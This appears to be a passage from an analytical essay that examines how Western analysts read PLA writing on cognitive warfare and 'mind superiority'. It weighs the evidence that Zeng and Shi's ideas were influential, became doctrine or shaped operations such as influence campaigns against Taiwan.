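In *The Future of China's Cognitive Warfare*, published in July 2022, Takagi uses a real war to examine the claim by senior PLA officers that a country can win by influencing minds alone.

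One of those officers is Guo Yunfei, president of the PLA's Information Engineering University. According to Takagi, Guo argued in 2020 that the cognitive domain will be the final arena of conflict between major powers, and that the brain could become the main battlefield because acting on it can influence people's emotions, judgments and actions. Another is Qi Jianguo, a former deputy chief of the PLA's general staff, who wrote that the countries ahead in new AI technology would be able to control human cognition, which he called the lifeline of national security. His article appeared on July 25, 2019, the day after the white paper.

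Guo is the nearest thing to a link between Takagi and the 2014 book. Naganuma cites Guo's June 2020 *PLA Daily* article, whose headline is that cognitive domain operations have entered an age of struggle for mind superiority. This is very probably the article that Chinascope translated with "brain control" in the title. Guo was using Zeng and Shi's term, though by 2020 he could have picked it up from many other writers. Takagi reports Guo's views on controlling the brain without saying where the term came from.

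Takagi tests these claims against two Russian campaigns. In 2014, unmarked soldiers occupied Crimea, Vladimir Putin denied that they were Russian, and Western media reported his denial within hours. Russian outlets also released false stories that supported one another, such as one about a massacre in Odesa and another about American media covering it up. Takagi counts this as a success for Russia. Zeng and Shi, by contrast, had described the West as the manipulator in Ukraine that year.

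The same approach failed abroad in 2022. The United States had published intelligence about Putin's plans before the invasion, so fewer people believed the Russian story, and President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv despite the threats. Ukraine won wide sympathy, which brought it weapons. But soldiers with drones and anti-tank missiles saved the capital, and Takagi thought sympathy alone would never recover the lost territory. Russia's cyberattacks also fell short, disrupting some systems without a decisive effect.

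Takagi concludes that "cognitive warfare alone cannot win wars." He adds that China could not subdue Taiwan solely by making nuclear threats, imposing a blockade, killing its leaders, spreading disinformation and cutting its communications. Three months earlier, he had written that Beijing intended to use intelligentized warfare to take control of Taiwan without a conventional war. The two statements are compatible, since a government can intend something that will fail, but Takagi had clearly become more skeptical.

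The war is a fair test of propaganda and intimidation, but a poor one of Pang's machines or direct action on the brain, because, as Takagi acknowledges, that technology did not yet exist. A few months of fighting also provide little evidence about tactics that Zeng and Shi expected to take decades.

### What the *PLA Daily* printed

So far Takagi had relied on a handful of prominent authors, who might not have been typical. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, tried a broader method. He examined every article on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published from January to December 2023, about 370 in all. The newspaper usually runs four such articles every Tuesday and Thursday. He found that 132 of them dealt with the military use of AI, and he counted the main uses they discussed:

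| Use of AI | Articles | Share of the 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping commanders decide | 40 | 30% |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | 20% |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 | 11% |
| Understanding the battlefield | 10 | 8% |

Other articles covered training, logistics and weapons development. The figure of 14 includes only articles that connect cognitive operations with AI, so it doesn't measure the newspaper's total interest in influencing minds. In their articles on AI, these writers discussed commanders' decisions almost three times as often as cognitive operations.

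In Takagi's summary of cognitive operations, the *PLA Daily* writers wanted to study people's online behavior and then send each group suitable messages, as advertisers do. They discussed false stories, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and suggested that language models such as ChatGPT could analyze public opinion and write disinformation. Some mentioned brain-computer interfaces. These operations have little in common with Pang's scenario of a robot in a president's room. One aim was to shift people's values, which is much closer to Zeng and Shi's ideas, though the tools are new.

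Takagi also corrected a criticism he had passed on in April 2022, that Chinese theorists overlooked the weaknesses of AI. The articles of 2023 showed that the theorists were well aware of them. They worried about weapons escaping control, biased training data, accidental escalation, and enemies feeding false information to AI systems. They remained optimistic because they expected AI to create a new kind of war in which many old problems would no longer matter. One comparison was with London's horse manure, which was a serious problem until cars replaced horses.

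By the spring of 2026, Takagi had partly distanced himself from the scenario he had made known to English readers. In an interview, *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (2026), he said that people often misunderstood China's efforts as a search for dramatic "mind control". He said the most ambitious ideas, including intimidating and directly manipulating leaders, "remain largely theoretical". According to Takagi, the *PLA Daily* discussed cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion and gave more space to practical uses of AI. He dated the essays to 2023–2024, but the published review covers only 2023.

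The PLA may not discuss its boldest plans in public newspapers. In *Total War on Taipei*, Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (July 2026) described a concept for capturing the city that Chinese military researchers circulated in restricted channels in March 2025. According to Small Wars Journal's *China’s New Vision for Capturing Taipei* (2026), the concept appeared in *Military Art*, an internal journal overseen by the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The researchers proposed cutting Taipei off from outside help, breaking the systems that keep it running and "collapsing cognitive cohesion" so that its people would lose the will to fight.

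The concept is not yet doctrine. It combines physical and psychological attack, which fits what Takagi concluded from the war in Ukraine. But one of its goals is also psychological collapse, which Takagi had found far less prominent in the *PLA Daily* than mass persuasion.

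## How influential and representative is the work?

People who call the 2014 book influential may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence. There is decent support for the claim that other PLA authors cite Shi and Zeng, at least if using the term "mind superiority" counts as well as citing the book. It is doubtful that Shi and Zeng coined the term, and nobody has yet shown that the PLA turned their ideas into doctrine or that those ideas guide its operations.

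The fullest source on all four is *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023), a long RAND report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finished the research in December 2021, so the report can't show what has happened since.

### Did Shi and Zeng coin the term?

In an endnote, Kania describes Shi and Zeng's book as the one that "coined this term most prominently". The hedge is sensible, because Tsuchiya had already found the term in a 2000 book about financial markets. Shi and Zeng can at most have given it a military meaning. In the main text, Kania introduces the term through the general He Fuchu.

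In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga credited Shi and Zeng with coining a different phrase, "national cognitive security". In 2023 he wrote that they seem to have done the first popular theoretical work, but that Lu Jixuan of the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute appears to have coined "the concept", and that "Zeng and others subsequently borrowed from Lu."

The concept attributed to Lu is probably the cognitive domain. The passage as a whole is about that subject, and so is Lu's 2012 book, whose subtitle describes it as research on cognitive domain operations. But the sentence before the attribution is about the book on mind superiority, which could mean that Lu invented that term instead.

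Even then, the claim is weak. Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces PLA research on operations in the cognitive domain to 2005, and he quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary that already places the domain beside land, sea, air and space. He cites only Lu's book as evidence of the borrowing and gives no page number or passage to compare. Shi and Zeng published their first article on cognition and war in July 2011, before that book came out. They may have drawn on Lu for their later work, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

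In the 2023 report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga also changes his preferred translation to "command of the mind." Unlike in 2019, he agrees with Kania and Tsuchiya that PLA Press published the book, which removes one reason for thinking it semi-official.

### Who cites them?

The only direct comparison of citations is in a 2019 endnote by Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who says that PLA articles cite Zeng and Shi's book more often than Lu's but gives no numbers. Being cited more often than Lu's book, which he could not obtain, is also weak evidence of influence.

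The two uses of the term from 2015, by Li Donghang and by Lan Zhouda and Ma Jianguang, show that it was in circulation about a year after the book appeared, though an author could use it without having read the book. Some of this early uptake came from Zeng's colleagues. Beauchamp-Mustafaga counts Lan and Ma among "Zeng and other NUDT researchers", and Kania links to their article on NUDT's own website.

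One sentence in the 2019 article seems to offer much more. "It has been cited by researchers from a wide variety of PLA institutions," Beauchamp-Mustafaga writes, and he names five:

- Base 311;
- NUDT;
- the Rocket Force's engineering university;
- the Army Command College;
- an electronic equipment test center in Luoyang.

A hurried reader could take "it" to mean the book, because Zeng and Shi are mentioned two sentences earlier. But "it" more naturally refers to the offensive potential of cognitive domain operations, which is the subject of the sentence in between.

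The supporting note lists only three articles by four authors, which is weak support for a claim about five institutions. Judging by their titles, the articles are about reorganizing the army, military communication in the new media, and the nature of modern war. Elsewhere, Beauchamp-Mustafaga discusses work on cognitive domain operations from Base 311 and NUDT, which would account for two of the five institutions. The list of institutions probably reflects the spread of that wider concept rather than citations of the book.

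The 2023 report has better evidence. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, PLA strategists most commonly use 制脑权 when they write about controlling the cognitive domain. If he is right, the word that Zeng and Shi promoted became the usual name for the goal. He doesn't give a count for this either. His charts show how often the *PLA Daily* mentioned cognitive domain operations and several competing ideas, but not mind superiority.

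One telling example, however, is Guo Yunfei's June 2020 article on the struggle for mind superiority. Because Guo headed the PLA's Information Engineering University, Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats the article as the "dominant framing" at least within the Strategic Support Force, though not as a consensus.

Support for mind superiority also comes from skeptics. In 2019 Huang Shiliang and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences attacked the enthusiasm in PLA journals for "neocortical warfare", an American idea from the 1990s about defeating an enemy by acting on the mind. They found that foreign researchers had largely abandoned it by 2004, a year before Chinese researchers took it up. Yet they did not treat mind superiority as another empty borrowed concept, and ended by urging the PLA to pursue it, along with biological and intelligence dominance.

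Guo's article also shows that the term "mind superiority" can spread further than the ideas behind it, since an officer can evidently call for it without wanting to deconstruct another country's national symbols. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads them, Zeng writes about countries and whole societies and worries about ideology, while Guo writes about technologies for use on individuals, at the level of a campaign or a battle, and leaves ideology out.

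By then, Zeng's own emphasis had shifted from the four tactics of 2014 toward brain science. In their October 2017 article, Zhu Xueling and Zeng wrote that advances in brain science were bringing about a new form of war. They divided a psychological operation into producing a message, sending it and influencing the person who receives it. They said the last step was the hardest to control, and they thought brain science would help with it.

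Writers other than Shi and Zeng also drew attention to the subject. Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits a second wave of interest to Wu Mingxi, a futurist at a Chinese ordnance research academy, who published a book on intelligentized warfare in 2020 and promoted it widely in the defense industry's media. Chen Dongheng used a competing term, "command of cognition" (制认知权), in the *PLA Daily* in April 2022. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks this term fits the PLA's naming conventions better than "mind superiority" does.

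### Has the PLA adopted their ideas as doctrine?

Kania is more careful about how representative the idea is in the notes than in the main text. Near the end of *Minds at War*, Kania describes mental dominance as something that "the PLA believes is essential to success in future warfare", which attributes the belief to the whole organization. But in note 34, Kania says that mental, biological and intelligence dominance have no official or doctrinal definition, and that such a concept often begins with one prominent researcher, becomes a subject of wider debate, and might eventually enter official planning. Kania does not claim that mind superiority had reached that stage.

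Kania sounds more confident in note 31, calling the PLA's thinking "relatively authoritative", but adds that these theories are unlikely to be part of official doctrine. The two statements are consistent if "authoritative" means that many senior people keep making the same argument. Most of a government's ministers can likewise favor a policy for years before it becomes law.

The phrase doesn't cover the 2014 book. It appears in a sentence about the PLA's interest in artificial intelligence, brain science and biotechnology, and Kania bases the judgment on numerous statements by "high-level military scientists and strategists". That description fits He Fuchu, a general, but it fits Zeng, a dean, only loosely, and Shi, who was a lecturer, even less.

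Senior authors are not necessarily neutral, either. Beauchamp-Mustafaga examines a 2015 article in which He, who had headed the PLA's medical research academy, argued for investing in military biotechnology on the grounds that weapons such as intercontinental missiles had reached their natural limits and biology offered better returns. The PLA was developing an improved intercontinental missile at the time. Beauchamp-Mustafaga says the article reads like an internal marketing pitch.

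Beauchamp-Mustafaga's method for judging authority is more explicit than Kania's. He looks at who employs an author, where the work appeared, whether the government paid for it, and whether the author has a record in the field. He set aside one article on AI and psychological warfare because its author taught at a forestry university, had written nothing else on the subject, and had no government grant or military publisher. The sources he ranks highest are the editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, which come from the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University, and books that the PLA uses for teaching. He says that no single source he used is authoritative by itself.

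Zeng and Shi would rank somewhere in the middle. They worked for the military, had a military publisher and had already written several articles. But their book wasn't an official statement of strategy, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga looks to NUDT, among other places, for applied research and to different institutions for theory.

The more authoritative books contained little on the subject when Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* mentions the cognitive domain without developing the idea. The National Defense University's 2020 edition adds it to the domains in which forces must coordinate and calls it 智. The same character appears in the term for intelligence dominance (制智权), though Beauchamp-Mustafaga finds that PLA writers use it more or less interchangeably with the ordinary word for cognition. The passage he quotes treats cognition as a domain of war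 but doesn't mention mind superiority. Even "cognitive domain operations", the more established term, had no formal definition in authoritative texts, and he suggests watching for one in the next defense white paper or strategy textbook.

Even if such a text does appear and describes winning over a foreign population in peacetime, it might owe nothing to Zeng and Shi. The Academy of Military Science's 2001 *Science of Military Strategy*, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga considers authoritative for its time, already has a section on "strategic psychological warfare", meaning psychological operations that affect a whole country. According to the section, this warfare goes on in peacetime as well as war, targets civilians as well as soldiers, and works through news reports, the arts, academic exchanges and ordinary contact between people. The section also says that the United States waged it against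 the Soviet bloc.

An official book had made a large part of Zeng and Shi's argument thirteen years earlier. They seem to have given an established view a memorable name and newer examples. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks, based on Zeng's 2017 article with Zhu, that Zeng's aims go beyond the traditional texts, though he allows that Zeng may be "just more explicit and perhaps somewhat bombastic".

### Do their ideas guide operations?

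Beauchamp-Mustafaga distinguishes talk from practice by looking for reports that the PLA has used a capability, as well as related research by Base 311, patents, funding from high-level grant programs, and appearances in exercises. He considers the manipulation of foreign social media well established, with "immense evidence" that the PLA, and Base 311 in particular, leads China's efforts. He also counts the lasers aimed at pilots as practice, though he isn't sure that their purpose was psychological.

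He finds little concrete evidence of investment or use for most of the other technologies in the literature. He says much of the writing reads "as much as internal marketing pitch as serious research". He is judging PLA work on psychological warfare technology in general, and the chapter names neither Zeng nor Shi.

But the reasons he gives for the salesmanship would apply to almost anyone in the field. Budgets were likely to grow more slowly, the Strategic Support Force was new and needed missions of its own, and psychological warfare is hard to represent in the computer models on which the PLA increasingly relies for planning. In 2018 a researcher at the Academy of Military Science complained that it was not yet possible to model actions in the cognitive domain. Specialists whose work is left out of the models have good reason to promise victory without fighting. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finds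 it hard to tell whether the most ambitious writers belong to the mainstream or are "outliers competing for resources".

Writers can apply a fashionable term to old ideas, as Chen Guoqiang did in a 2016 *PLA Daily* article. Chen urged the air force's paratroopers to take up cognitive domain operations, arguing that radio broadcasts and leaflets were out of date. The article's recommendations included spreading propaganda behind enemy lines, sowing discord, encouraging defections, and keeping one's own troops in good psychological health. Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls the article shallow and unoriginal, and notes that PLA specialists had been urging much the same for years. So a mention of the cognitive domain or mind superiority in a unit's plans wouldn't by itself prove that the unit's work had changed.

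Later articles make a stronger case for the wider concept of cognitive domain operations. In *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain*, Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023) write that this concept appears to be behind some real operations, above all political interference in Taiwan. They describe its goal as "command of the mind" or "command of cognition". Together, these statements make it sound as if Chinese operatives in Taiwan were pursuing Zeng and Shi's goal.

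Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga cite the 2023 RAND report for the statement about the goal. For the statement about Taiwan, they cite the 2018 article by engineers at Base 311 about equipment and social media. They don't quote anyone involved in an operation who named mind superiority as the aim.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024), in *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, called cognitive domain operations the Chinese military's new primary concept for influence operations. Their main evidence is a 2022 master's thesis from the Information Engineering University. The student, Yu Caixian, translated part of a Vietnamese book on military culture and said the purpose was to help China conduct such operations against Vietnam. Yu added a disclaimer disagreeing with what the book said about China.

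Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith treat the thesis as direct evidence of planning and call it "unusually authoritative" because the university belonged to the force that ran such operations. PLA texts rarely name a target so plainly. But students have to justify their projects, and citing a popular military concept is a convenient way to do that. The thesis is good evidence that the concept had reached the classroom, but weaker evidence that anyone was planning a campaign.

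The same university's president, Guo, had written about the struggle for mind superiority two years before. This is about the closest link in the published evidence between the term and people who prepare operations, and it consists only of a shared institution. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith mention neither mind superiority nor its two promoters in their main text.

### How the phrase travels in English

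None of these analysts directly disputes another's reading of Zeng and Shi. Beauchamp-Mustafaga comes closest in the 2023 report's review of earlier research, where he notes that *Minds at War* doesn't connect its material with the broader Chinese theory of psychological warfare. He makes the point mildly, since that wasn't Kania's focus. Because the analysts don't argue openly, readers can easily miss how much the meaning of "mind superiority" changes from one author to the next.

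By 2026 an analyst could use the phrase without relying on the Chinese text. Gershaneck (2026), in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, an article for the US Marine Corps University Press, uses two English versions of it. One of them, "mind dominance," comes from a 2024 US Defense Department report, which defines it as using information to influence public opinion and so change a nation's social system. That definition is fairly faithful to Zeng, who had written with Zhu about changing the social systems of other countries. But Gershaneck introduces the phrase without the Chinese term or the names of the people who promoted it.

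In Gershaneck's own definition of Chinese cognitive warfare, the attacker tries to achieve "mind superiority" over a whole society, using means that include "weaponized neuroscience" and "nonkinetic neurocognitive weapons". The four tactics of 2014 did not require neuroscience or neurocognitive weapons.

The Pentagon's reports also deserve some caution as evidence. Gershaneck quotes the 2024 report's description of cognitive domain operations, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith quote the same words from the October 2023 report. The department reused its wording, so the two quotations amount to one assessment. Gershaneck does say the department drew on authoritative PLA documents when it assessed how the PLA would use such operations. If those documents define the concept, they would be better evidence of official adoption than anything in the RAND report, but Gershaneck doesn't name them there.

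The article opens with a quotation about "the battle for brain control", which Gershaneck attributes to *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, on June 20, 2020. The wording is so close to passages in Guo's *PLA Daily* article of June 2 that the *Qiushi* text is very probably a reprint. Gershaneck then presents the idea as the party's view. A reprint in the party's journal is a sign of approval, but the argument began as one officer's essay.

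The description of the mind-disrupting microwaves from the 2018 framework by Luo Yuyan and colleagues changes in a similar way. In the framework, they belonged to a category of technology that six researchers considered important. Gershaneck describes them in almost the same words as Beauchamp-Mustafaga did in 2019, but as something China has and uses to attack people.
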